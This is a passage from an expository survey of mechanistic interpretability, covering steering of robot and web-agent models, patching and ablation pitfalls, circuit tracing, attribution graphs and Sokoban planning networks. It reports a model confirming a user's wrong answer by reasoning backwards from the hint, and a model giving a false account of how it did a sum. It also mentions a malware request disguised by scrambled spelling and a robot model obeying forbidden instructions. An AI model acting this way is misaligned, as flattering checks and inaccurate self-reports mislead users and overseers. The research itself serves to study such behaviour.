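A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Most start out as models trained on pictures and text, so they might still represent the meanings of words like "slow". Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons that represent such meanings. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. They projected each neuron's vector onto the model's vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, and picked groups of neurons whose top words included terms such as "fast", "slow" and "up". They then held each group's activations at a constant value while the robot worked.

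In simulation, the "fast" groups in a model called OpenVLA produced robot hand movements that were on average 27.73% larger than those from the "slow" groups. Neurons for "up" had little effect in the first half of the network and much more in the second.

The researchers also tested the model π0-FAST on a physical arm, with six neurons in each group. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest steps, but steering the "high" or "fast" neurons gave results similar to no intervention. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal path as high and fast. Steering random neurons had little effect, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction had less effect than steering. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations at several heights and speeds, so steering may have selected among movements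 it had just learned. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands while the computer logged what the steered model would have commanded, so the test did not measure whether steering slowed the arm itself.

Strong steering at a fixed value can keep a robot from finishing its task. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that holding the neurons at 20 cut OpenVLA's success rate in simulation from 71.37% to 27.37% when the aim was to raise the arm, and to 1.8% when the aim was to speed it up. When they used feedback to adjust the strength at every step, success recovered to between 71% and 76%. But the controller protected the task largely by not steering, since the arm's average speed over the four sets of tasks was 14.2 cm/s both without steering and under the best feedback controller, compared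 with 12.3 cm/s at the fixed value of 20. On a second benchmark the same kind of controller did better, raising speed from 16.93 to 21.38 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, got larger effects by steering along the direction of a probe. They trained a linear probe f(h) = w · h + b to predict some aspect of the robot's behaviour, such as how it would grasp a mug, and chose a target range for the prediction. Whenever f(h) fell outside the range, they added the smallest vector that would bring it to the nearest edge, t:

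h ← h + (t − f(h)) w / ‖w‖²

The researchers added nothing if the prediction was already in range. A physical arm asked to pick up a full mug took it by the handle in 14% of runs without steering, 38% with the method of Häon and colleagues and 74% with the probe. When asked to choose something for a blender, it picked a banana over a metal fork in about half of the unsteered runs and in all 50 steered ones. A similar test with a glass and a plastic bowl for an oven gave the same result. The researchers counted a run as successful if the arm picked up the object, even if it didn't finish the task. They had fitted the probes on runs of the same tasks.

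Steering does not always change which object a robot chooses. In an experiment in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering towards or away from a particular mug changed the robot's path and pace, but the robot still went to the same white mug first.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether robot models move toward an object or toward its previous position. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then patched them in at every step as the model ran in a different scene with a different instruction. The model π0.5 followed the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a physical arm, after the researchers moved the target object by 10–15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on the wrong block or on nothing. They conclude that the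 model's movements are tied to fixed coordinates.

The patching supports less than that. The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component, which leaves very little of g to run, and activations so close to the output would be expected to specify a movement in coordinates. The arm also went to the moved object without patching, so at least in that set-up the earlier layers did update the position from the camera image. The study's behavioural tests are more troubling, because π0.5 performed tasks it was told not to do in 96.7% of 30 trials, even though a probe could classify the type of instruction from its activations with over 99% accuracy.

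### A web agent that invents page elements

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026) studied a naturally occurring failure. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct work on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose something that was not on the list, often a "Search" box that the page did not have.

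A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted invented actions before the model had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Steering along a probe's direction, at the token where the model begins to name the page element, turned 85% of the invented actions into valid ones but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. A valid action here is any action on the list, whether or not it is a sensible next step.

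The researchers could not explain why the errors happened. When they presented the same list of actions in a different format, the steering vector corrected only 58% of the errors, so the direction they had found was partly specific to the original format. Editing particular attention heads and MLPs corrected at most 8.9% of them.

Patching requires pairs of runs that differ in one respect, like those Gong and colleagues had with their verbs, but the researchers could not make such pairs here. They tried deleting the action that the model had correctly chosen, but this led the model to invent an action only 38% of the time. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases and were often on different parts of the site. Scrambling the list of actions did not produce clean pairs either, because in about half of the valid steps the model had used the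 same element earlier and could copy its name from its own history.

So the steering vector is a usable fix for one prompt format, but it explains only a little more than the probe does, because it doesn't identify what in the page or the history makes the model go wrong.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, by producing the expected action through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen when patching along a single direction.

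The e-mail assistant can illustrate this with two extra numbers. Let p be a copy of b that no later step uses, and let q be a number that is 0 on every real message but would matter if it were not:

logit(send) = a − b − 2q

logit(ask) = b + 2q

The assistant sends a message that has a = 3, b = 1, p = 1 and q = 0. A researcher then patches in the value from a message with b = 2 and p = 2, but only along the direction that points equally along p and q. This adds ½ to both p and q. With q at ½, the logits become 1 for sending and 2 for asking, as if b had risen to 2, so the assistant asks first. The change in action comes entirely from q, which does not vary between messages unless it is patched. Doubt normally affects the action through b, which the patch leaves unchanged, and p varies with doubt but has no effect on the action. The researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude from this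 result that she had found where the assistant represents doubt.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models. They test a direction by removing the part that later weights ignore, here p, and checking whether the patch still works. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also classifies as illusions explanations that everyone would accept, and that the cases found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides agree that the patch changes the output, but they disagree about when that counts as finding the network's own mechanism.

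The danger is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect. The tool-call vector carries less risk because it is the average difference between two sets of real activations, so any number that is the same in both sets cancels out. The risk is higher for the web agent's vector, which is made by dividing a classifier's weights by how much each number in the activation normally varies. This gives extra weight to numbers that hardly vary.

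### Compensation

Ablation has the opposite weakness. It can make a component seem dispensable when the model normally relies on it, because other components compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind removed one attention layer from a language model and found that a later attention layer contributed more than before, partly compensating for the missing layer. Some of the compensation comes from rescaling. Removing a large contribution makes the final vector shorter, so the rescaling step divides by a smaller s and every remaining contribution grows.

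One remedy is to compare the component's direct contribution to the logit with how far the logit falls after the ablation. If the contribution was 3 and the logit falls by 1, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 2. Another remedy is to ablate several components together.

A weak effect can also mean that several components already did the same job, without any of them reacting to the loss. An ablation that does nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use what was removed. When Grant and colleagues ablated single features in their robot models, 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations showed no effect, depending on the model. They interpret this as concepts being spread over several features. Gong and colleagues identified 18 components of Qwen3-8B whose outputs, patched together into "discuss" prompts, restored the full difference in the model's score for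 calling the tool. Replacing the same 18 in "write" prompts removed only 60% of it. Random sets of 18 components restored 98%, so a high sufficiency score alone is little evidence of which components the model relies on.

### Activations the network never has

The last objection applies to every method that writes new numbers into a network. Training shaped g to respond to the activations that h produces, so if an experimenter supplies different ones, the output may show only how the network fails on unfamiliar activations. Setting a component's output to zero carries this risk if that output is never normally near zero, so many researchers prefer to replace it with an average or a value from another run. Even these replacements can create a combination of activations that no input would produce.

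In the web-agent study, when Aghzal and colleagues multiplied the output of one MLP by ten, the agent's actions became invalid. But they were strings of nonsense, unlike the plausible "Search" boxes that the agent invents on its own, so the intervention gave no information about the natural errors. The effect of their steering vector also depended on its strength. At a strength of 40, it corrected 85% of errors, but at 80 it corrected none and spoiled 96.9% of the valid actions.

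Researchers can guard against this by keeping the change about as large as the differences between real activations. The tool-call vector is about that size on the coding prompts, because adding it moves the average "discuss" activation exactly onto the average "write" activation for the 300 pairs used to compute it. This may not hold in the middle of a long customer-service conversation.

Comparing μ with a random vector of the same length also helps, but this is a fairly easy test to pass. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and a random direction will mostly miss the ones the network uses. A harder test would use a vector of the same length taken from another real contrast, such as polite and rude requests. If μ changed the tool calls and that vector did not, the case that μ is specifically about calling tools would be considerably stronger.

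## Tracing the circuit between representation and output

If the tool-call vector passed that harder test, it would be fairly certain that one direction at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B affects tool calls in particular. It would still be unclear what computes the value along that direction and how later layers turn it into a logit. Circuit analysis tries to answer both questions by finding a circuit, the part of a network's computation graph that carries out a given behaviour. The usual procedure, as Khadka sets it out in *MechRL* (2026), goes roughly like this:

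1. Choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it, and fix a metric for how strongly the model shows it.
2. Draw the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries one component's output to another's input.
3. Remove the edges that the behaviour does not need, by overwriting what they carry with values from a different run, and check the metric after each removal.
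4. Run the remaining circuit alone, with everything outside it overwritten, and compare its output with the full model's.

The graph of connections between components is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and because each adds to a residual stream that all later components read, the graph has about 32,000 edges. The tracing procedure also doesn't determine what each remaining component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes finding these roles as a cycle in which researchers propose a role for a component, test it by intervention, and revise the proposal if the test fails.

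### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is "John", the indirect object. Their metric was the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". They started at the output and patched backwards, one route at a time, to find which heads affected the metric and which earlier heads affected those.

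The resulting circuit has 26 heads of seven types. Duplicate token heads at the second "Mary" attend to the first one and record that the name is a repeat. Two other types produce a similar result in two steps. Previous token heads copy information about the first "Mary" onto the word after it, and induction heads at the second "Mary" read it from there. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry the result to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Their output makes the name mover heads attend less to "Mary", so these heads attend mostly to "John" and copy that name to the output.

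The remaining two types are negative name mover heads and backup name mover heads. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Backup name mover heads do little until an experimenter ablates the name movers, and then they copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a larger model.

In effect, the circuit outputs whichever name has not been repeated. This rule gives the right answer on these sentences, but it does not depend on who is giving and who is receiving. Wang and colleagues used this to predict which new inputs would make the model fail. When they added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one about 23% of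 the time, up from less than 1%. This is a trivial case of the nursing problem, where a network gets every decision right by relying on the name of a college.

### Faithfulness scores

To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences of the same form that named three different people. The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, so it kept 87% of the full model's.

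Later work usually compares the circuit with a model in which everything has been ablated. Arora and colleagues, for example, use two scores:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the metric for the full model, m(C) is the metric after ablating everything outside the circuit, m(rest) is the metric after ablating the circuit itself, and m(∅) is the metric after ablating everything. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness, because nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour.

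In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders reported in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the ablation, such as whether the experimenter overwrites whole components or single edges, and with what values. The e-mail assistant shows why. Let the metric be logit(send) − logit(ask), which equals a − 2b. For the message with a = 3 and b = 1, the full assistant scores 1. Suppose a researcher proposes that doubt (b) is the whole circuit and overwrites urgency (a).

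| Values used to overwrite | m(∅) | m(C) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Averages over all mail (a = 2, b = 1.5) | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Averages over urgent mail (a = 3, b = 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The proposed circuit is the same in each row. With averages from urgent mail, it only has to account for how the assistant distinguishes between urgent messages, and doubt is enough for that. The 87% for GPT-2 small depends on a similar choice. The averages came from sentences of the same form, so they still indicated that a name came next, and the circuit did not have to account for how the model determines this. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the ablation left in place.

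### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning step with ACDC. It works backwards from the output, ablating each edge in turn and deleting it if the output changes by less than a set threshold. This requires running the model thousands of times for each behaviour.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once. If an edge carries e in the original run and e′ in the other run, the estimate is

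effect of patching ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

where the derivative says how fast the metric changes as e changes. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the edges. But this is a straight-line estimate, and it goes wrong where the real response bends, for example when a patch switches on a neuron that was off. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the derivative over several points between e and e′.

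Khadka tried to make the search itself a learned skill. He trained a policy, by reinforcement learning, to prune GPT-2 small's graph on twelve behaviours. The policy received a reward for each edge it removed and a heavy penalty if faithfulness fell below a target. He measured faithfulness by how closely the circuit's probabilities for the next token matched the full model's. He then applied the frozen policy to seven new behaviours. Its circuits included all seven of the components that earlier researchers had identified for choosing a pronoun's gender, and 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. On most behaviours its circuits were larger than ACDC's. Results on three behaviours, with a target of 0.9, give an idea of the differences:

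| Behaviour | ACDC | Attribution with integrated gradients | Khadka's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the indirect object | 211 edges (0.90) | 1,000 edges (0.91) | 1,123 edges (0.96) |
| Naming a year later than a given one | 84 edges (0.94) | 100 edges (0.93) | 464 edges (0.98) |
| Naming a country's capital | 113 edges (0.72) | 3,000 edges (0.89) | 650 edges (0.89) |

A circuit of 211 edges and one of 1,000 both pass the test for choosing the indirect object, so passing does not identify a unique mechanism. None of the three methods reached 0.9 on the capitals task. When Khadka scored the edges by a different metric, attribution did reach 0.9, but it needed the maximum of 3,000 edges. Recalling a fact seems to involve many more parts of the model than comparing two numbers.

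These searches also identify only whole attention heads and MLPs. Knowing that an MLP matters to a decision means knowing that a few thousand neurons matter, which is little help in working out which considerations they respond to.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most circuit work since 2024 has therefore used smaller units, usually features from a second model. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and computes a long list of feature strengths f, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

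f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, an autoencoder with more features than x has numbers could copy x perfectly without revealing anything about its structure.

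Sparse autoencoders describe a representation at one point in the network. To connect a feature before an MLP with a feature after it, a researcher still has to get through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. A transcoder avoids this by learning to do the MLP's job. It reads the MLP's input x and tries to predict the MLP's output y:

‖y − (W_dec f + b_dec)‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

A transcoder feature's direct effect on a later feature, through the residual stream, is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight.

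Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes. A plausible label is weak evidence by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, points out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as a statistician would.

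### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for turning features into a diagram of how a model produces one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, began with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. It minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · f_i)

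where ℓ runs over layers and ŷ_ℓ is the sum of what all features up to layer ℓ contribute there. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features instead of adding up their strengths. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Swapping the MLPs for the transcoder gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, leaving out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. The best version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the remaining prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model, which makes two corrections.

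Researchers first freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws from each other position) and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. With these fixed, features affect each other only by multiplication and addition. Researchers then add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's. The resulting local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly, but the error terms guarantee this however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

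The attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely output. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A(s→t) = f_s · w(s→t)

and the edges into a feature add up to its input before the nonlinear step (apart from a constant). Error nodes have edges leading out of them but none leading in, since nobody knows what produced them.

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of these scaled values, the influence of each node on each other node, over paths of any length, is

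B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". One example prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". Its graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying D, A and G in the right places, and these paths met at a feature group for saying "DAG".

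The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. The researchers usually set a group of features to the negative of their normal strength and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Suppressing either the "Digital" group or the "Analytics" group weakened the features for saying "DA", as expected. Across many pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

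These tests are fairly lenient. The researchers alter whole groups at once, keep the attention patterns frozen, and generally report the range of layers where the intervention worked best. Predictions also get worse further from the change. One layer later, the local replacement model and the original respond in much the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies build up layer by layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain from an early representation to an action.

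### A rhyme, a sum and a hint

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although a model that produces one token at a time could in principle choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature instead, it wrote a different line that led up to "green".

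This is strong evidence because the intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. It also shows that explaining actions one token at a time can mislead. Someone who traced only the word "rabbit" might conclude that the model chose it at the end of the line, when the model had already represented a candidate rhyme several words earlier.

In the second case, the sum 36 + 59, the graph had parallel paths that together gave 95. One path estimated the answer at around 92. Another used only the last digits and had a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promoted answers ending in 5.

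The last-digit feature is a kind of entry in a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such entries. Before the nonlinear step, a feature's input is a weighted sum, so if one part depends on the first number and another on the second, then

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Suppose a feature is active whenever the total is 5. Both terms on the left are then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature would wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect a total from the separate numbers in one step. The model needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide.

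Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. They suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned separately how to do them. A model's account of its own method can therefore be fluent, conventional and false even when nothing is at stake. This doesn't make the answer wrong, or show that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

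The third case bears most directly on soundness. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate such a cosine unaided. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 to get 4, and wrote that the user's answer was correct. The graph for the "8" in "0.8" showed the model working backwards, using the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to reach a number that would give 4. When the square root of 0.64 replaced the cosine, the graph showed the model working forwards from 64 to 8.

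The cosine, taken in radians, is about 0.755, which would make the right answer 3. The user asked the model to check an answer, and that answer determined the result of the check. The written steps look like an ordinary calculation. Here the circuit showed which considerations drove the action, information missing from both the output and the chain of thought, although one prompt cannot show how often this happens. A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, points out that this resembles the rhyme. In both cases the model settles on the end first and then finds steps that lead there. This kind of mechanism is harmless in a poem but a serious fault in a check, so the mechanism alone does not determine whether the mapping is sound.

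### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those describe only part of what the model did. They also chose which prompts to study, so the rate could well be lower for an agent's ordinary work.

The method takes attention patterns as given, which causes some of its worst failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but omitted how the model determined that B was correct, because that step depended on which option the model attended to. An agent that picks a tool or a button from a list in its prompt is doing something similar to answering a multiple-choice question, so a graph could easily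 omit how the agent made its choice.

Error nodes can hide the important step too. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, the model refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the refusal, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If it invents a fact about someone it only half recognises, part of the explanation is that those features were inactive, so a standard graph leaves them out.

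Another limitation is that each graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders split them more finely.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outside researchers build these graphs for open models. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tested its own version of the method on GPT-2 small with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work by Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year, whatever that year is. The transcoder features activated most strongly on texts full of increasing numbers, as expected, but the direct effect of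 one of the most influential features hardly depended on the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Goodfire notes that this measures each feature in isolation and that several together might still compare the years correctly, but the graph of one prompt had not recovered the general rule.

The labels researchers give features are another weak point. Ameisen and colleagues checked addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that they had mislabelled several on the basis of example texts. For instance, they had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to mean "the total ends in 5". Features to do with harm, consent or fairness have no complete set of cases to check against, so mislabelling would be more common there and harder to notice.

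### Neurons or learned features

The transcoder introduces the error terms and split features, so a circuit made of the model's own neurons would have neither. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features performed much better than neurons on their measures, but they had selected the neurons only by how strongly they were active. Arora and colleagues point out that this left out the most direct comparison, which would have run the same tracing method on neurons instead of transcoder features.

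Arora and colleagues instead selected neurons by attribution. They also treated the numbers inside the MLP, just after the nonlinear step, as neurons, whereas earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the MLP's output vector. The nonlinear step acts on each number separately, so each may have its own meaning. This change alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. With both changes, they found a circuit of about 200 neurons for choosing a singular or plural verb.

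The researchers then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question from the Anthropic study, which was to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Picking neurons by their descriptions makes a coherent story likely, so the steering results are stronger evidence than the groups themselves. Changing the strength of five of the six groups altered the model's answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, steering a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model give the state instead of its capital.

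The connections are much less compact than the neurons. For the choice of verb, the circuit needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they see automatic grouping and description as the way forward.

Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers should study the network directly rather than through a second model. Besides auditing language models, he retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but by his count 99–100% were in the new version, which used the same training data and was no larger. He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect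 related things as well. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If he is right, researchers may be able to explain a neuron's several functions by tracing how it acquired them.

Tigges and colleagues tested how well such descriptions capture what neurons do. Given only a neuron's description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, though this test was easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage at high activations. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture most of what these neurons do when strongly active.

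Critics have questioned how far these findings go. Tigges and colleagues found that the model could do without 92.2% of its neuron activations, but it was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and they left one sub-network that is always on untouched. inneratom-ai counted that sub-network too and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the findings but returns to the field's original aims of explaining unexpected and harmful behaviour and anticipating it in future models. Neuron circuits have not yet achieved much towards those aims. They account for verb endings and state capitals, but nobody has used one to explain why an agent made a complex decision.

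Neurons have been more useful for safety in other ways. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These uses require only a few relevant neurons, which is much easier than fully explaining how the model gets from its representations to its action.

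A circuit built from neurons still doesn't explain attention. Arora and colleagues freeze the attention patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues do, when they calculate how much each neuron contributes. A circuit of neurons for the question about the war would therefore probably also fail to show how the model gets from representing 1945 as the answer to outputting "B".

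## Game-playing agents whose decision process has been worked out

Explanations of how a network acts are far more complete for small networks that have no attention components and only choose moves in a game. The most complete so far is probably for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers can trace a plan inside it from the first few squares to the move it produces, and they can judge the result by an undisputed standard, whether the network solves the puzzle.

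### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, the player moves through a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in the main studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has a memory of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Small tables of weights called kernels update the numbers at each square, mostly using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. The three layers run in order three times before each move, and each round is called a tick. The memory carries over between moves, so the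 network can keep developing a plan while the agent walks.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, rewarding good play without building in a model of the game for looking ahead. The network still behaved as if it planned, solving more levels when it had extra ticks of computation before its first move. But a large collection of learned habits might also benefit from extra computation, so behaviour alone could not show whether the network planned.

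### Decoding and editing a plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for two concepts at each square. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other was the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. A linear probe given the 32 numbers for one square in one layer predicted both concepts far better than a probe given the board itself. The probe had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself.

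The researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, which usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some changed course after reaching a dead end. The researchers then held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. Over those five steps, which contain 15 ticks, the decoded plan became a steadily better prediction of what the agent later did.

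To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. A trial counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. Depending on the layer, the edits succeeded in 90–99% of levels when the agent had to walk the long way and in 56–81% when it had to push a box the long way. Vectors of similar length from untrained probes succeeded in 28–34% and 4–32%, respectively.

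AI systems can now do part of this research. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks plan. The agents, which had no web access, recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings from the study by Bush and colleagues, but they missed that the network searches from both ends and did less well on interventions. The underlying language models may have seen the original paper in training, although other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

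### Channels that hold a path

Bush and colleagues showed that the plan exists and affects the moves, but not how the weights produce it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this for another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that they could read the plan from individual channels without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

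| Type of channel | Number | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where the agent will push boxes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will walk in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | The positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

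The first three types are the path channels. To test the labels, the researchers erased what channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

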